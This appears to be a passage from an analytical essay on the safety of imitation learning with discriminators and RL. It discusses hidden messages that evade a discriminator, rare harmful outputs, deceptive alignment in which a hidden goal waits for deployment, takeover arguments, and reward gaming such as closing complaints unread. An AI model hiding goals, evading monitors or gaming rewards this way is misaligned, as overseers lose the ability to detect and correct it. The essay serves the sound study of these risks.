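Suppose 40 yes-or-no choices determine a change. The generator makes 40 choices, but a discriminator that has to test the combinations one at a time faces $2^{40}$ of them, about 1.1 trillion. With 60 choices, the generator does 50% more work and the discriminator does about a million times as much. Giving the discriminator 1,000 times the generator's computing power wouldn't be enough, and one commenter says it might need exponentially more.

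That is the worst case. Many changes are easy to find without trying every possibility. For example, a discriminator will soon detect that a generator apologises too often.

The proposer considers the example under discussion, a hidden message to someone outside, "really really unlikely", since the recipient would have to be looking for the message and the discriminator's statistical checks might expose it. The proposer adds that if the risk proved serious, developers could show the system's answers to a small group instead of publishing them. This makes the example less worrying but doesn't remove the asymmetry, because a small group can still trust an answer that is wrong in a way neither they nor the discriminator can detect.

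The proposer also compares the discriminator to a person trying to distinguish tools made by chimpanzees from tools made by human impostors. Without simulating a chimpanzee's brain, that person would reject a steel spear, or a stone one with a neatly tied cord, and accept a roughly sharpened stick. But an impostor who can pass only with sharpened sticks can still choose which stick to hand over and when to do it.

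Another commenter asks how the discriminator would have judged AlphaGo if the generator had submitted it a year before people invented it. To recognize it as something people could have made, the discriminator would have needed a good estimate of what the best researchers can achieve.

A commenter notes that the asymmetry seems less relevant when imitation is the only goal, because training then doesn't reward the generator for undetectable changes. Such changes could still arise by accident, since training doesn't discourage them either.

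### One harmful act in a million

A discriminator can also miss an easily recognised harmful act because it is rare. Suppose the shop's generator threatens a customer with legal action in one reply in a million, and the staff never do. If the discriminator trains on 4,000 generated replies, there is only a 0.4 per cent chance that they include a threat.

The generator writes more replies than that during training. With 4,000 complaints, eight replies to each and two passes through the data, it writes 64,000. The chance that any of them contains a threat is still about 6 per cent. Reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability only of replies the generator samples, so most runs would never penalise a threat.

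If the only difference were a threat in one of every million generated replies, even a perfect discriminator would barely do better than guessing. The total variation distance between the staff's replies and the generator's would be one in a million, which limits accuracy on balanced data to 50.00005 per cent. Yet a generator that answers a million complaints would have a 63 per cent chance of making at least one threat. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million, the shop would need about 3 million replies without a threat.

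Supervised fine-tuning has the same weakness, because moving a millionth of the total probability to threats raises the average loss by only about 0.000001.

Rare accidents matter most when a single output can do serious harm, such as sending a large payment to the wrong account. Independent accidents are unlikely to cause a catastrophe that takes many steps. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident, three in a row would happen once in $10^{18}$ attempts. Such a catastrophe would be likely only if something made the harmful steps happen together. The wider dispute is largely about whether an imitator could contain a goal or plan that does this.

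### Passing a test and behaving the same way afterwards

A stronger claim is that an AI that passes a Turing test as a particular person is aligned, meaning that it acts in line with human values at least as well as that person does. This follows if the AI would make the same choices as the person in every situation, observed or not, because its inner workings then wouldn't matter. But no test can establish that it would.

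A skilled impostor can also pass the test. Someone who wants the keys to a shop's stockroom in order to rob it will behave like an honest employee during a trial week, so the owner learns little from the trial.

Defenders of the claim that a system is safe if it is indistinguishable from a human can define the test to include everything the system will ever do. A system that steals would then fail the test, but only after the theft. Passing this version of the test nearly means that the system is as safe as a person, so it can't also be evidence that the system is safe.

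Another possible defence is to choose the smallest model that imitates the person well, since an extra hidden goal would make the model larger. This assumes that human behaviour is simpler to represent than the goal. David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) gives a reason to expect the opposite.

### Krueger's simple rule

According to Cohen and Hutter, Krueger argues that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator may adopt the simpler rule wherever it fits the demonstrations. In a similar situation later, it would pursue X optimally, which might involve taking control of any resources that could help. Krueger therefore rejects the premise that human-like behaviour continues outside training.

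The shop might see a mild version of this. In simple cases, its staff always close a complaint as quickly as the rules allow, so "close the complaint quickly" and "do what the staff do" fit the demonstrations equally well. If the generator has learned the first goal and the shop later lets it close complaints itself, it could close them unread.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and a model that described people as acting like people in most situations but as perfect planners in a few would be strange. They also argue that the data would never fit the optimal rule, because nobody has ever tried to take over the world just to make sure they finished a task. Even people who agonise for hours over the wording of a paper behave very differently from a system that would do that.

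This is convincing for extreme behaviour and a large, varied dataset. It is less convincing for the shop, whose few thousand replies might not distinguish the two rules. A messy learning system might also confuse two similar rules, but Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change that would improve its predictions.

### Five other ways an imitator might go wrong

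Cohen and Hutter rebut five more arguments, most of which describe some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that a system may need to choose what to think about in order to predict accurately. A part of the system that makes those choices would have accurate prediction as its goal, and could pursue that goal better if it controlled the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has only ever affected a computation, so it can explain all its past effects with a simple model that ends when the prediction is complete. A model in which its choices also affect the outside world would be more complicated and no more accurate, so the part has no reason to adopt it.

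Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2023, that a system able to simulate people planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter agree but say it doesn't follow that anything would carry out the plans. A planning routine might work out which emails would get computers built, but this has no effect unless something sends them. People also plan rather lazily, so imitating them doesn't require a routine that considers every possible means.

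Christiano's 2016 argument is the strangest, and he considers it only possibly correct. A good predictor compares many explanations of its data. One is that intelligent beings elsewhere are producing the data, hoping that a predictor will copy them and that they can then influence its world with well-timed "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter reply that such beings would have to pick our world from a range of important, exploitable worlds. A simpler explanation is that the data came straight from that range, without the beings. If the explanation with the beings were more plausible, we should believe it about our own lives too.

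The essayist Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that a text imitator might conclude it was writing the origin story of a superintelligent AI and act out the rest. Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss but not likely. Cohen and Hutter note that a human author can describe a takeover in a story without knowing how to carry one out, so an accurate imitation of that author wouldn't contain a plan that works in the real world. This protects against actions beyond human ability, but a generator with access to a shop's accounts could still copy a character who commits ordinary fraud.

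### Deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, could also occur in a network trained to imitate humans. The network could come to contain a part with its own goal. If that part predicted that training would change it whenever the network imitated badly, it would let the network imitate well until deployment and then pursue its goal. Because the network would imitate perfectly during training, a discriminator that reads only its outputs couldn't detect the goal.

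Cohen and Hutter doubt that such a part would come to believe that it persists through training and later affects the outside world. It would need both beliefs to behave this way, but imitating people in a single situation requires neither. However, internet text describes how developers train and deploy language models, so a model trained on that text may acquire these beliefs more easily than Cohen and Hutter suggest.

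Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the part of the network with the hidden goal. Another part must work out what a person would do, or the imitation would fail. During training, the part with the hidden goal only ever approves that answer, and Cohen and Hutter say that "a rock could do that". Training should replace it with something that always approves, or use its parameters for something more useful. Even a very capable part could hardly prevent this, since its only safe choice is to approve.

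They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. If the same parameters both imitate people and serve the hidden goal, it is harder to guarantee that training will weaken the goal without weakening the imitation. They still expect training to favour imitation in that case.

### What changes when a discriminator supplies the reward

Cohen and Hutter limit their conclusion to supervised learning. They consider reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term much more dangerous, and suggest that regulators treat the two differently.

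The shop's training loop takes its target from human demonstrations but trains with reinforcement learning. Scoring each reply separately at least removes the direct reward for long plans. But Cohen and Hutter object to the argument for deceptive alignment partly because Hubinger and colleagues based it on agents trained with policy gradients, a family of reinforcement learning methods, rather than on imitators. The shop's generator is trained with GRPO, which belongs to that family, so this objection is no reason to rule out deceptive alignment in the generator.

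A KL penalty is meant to make the generator safer by keeping it close to a model that only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) warns that a reward which is wrong "even only rarely" can lead to very bad behaviour. It shows that the penalty does not reliably prevent this when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor, which assigns probability to many possible explanations of what a trusted person does.

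Such a penalty can be too weak, for example when the generator can close complaints unread. If the staff would never do this, a penalty based on their true behaviour would be infinite. But the imitator has never seen anyone use the new button, so it might give closing the complaint a probability of one in 1,000. With $\beta$ at 0.02, the penalty for doing it every time is then only 0.14, the same as for the false courier booking. If closing complaints unread raises the reward by more than that, training will favour it.
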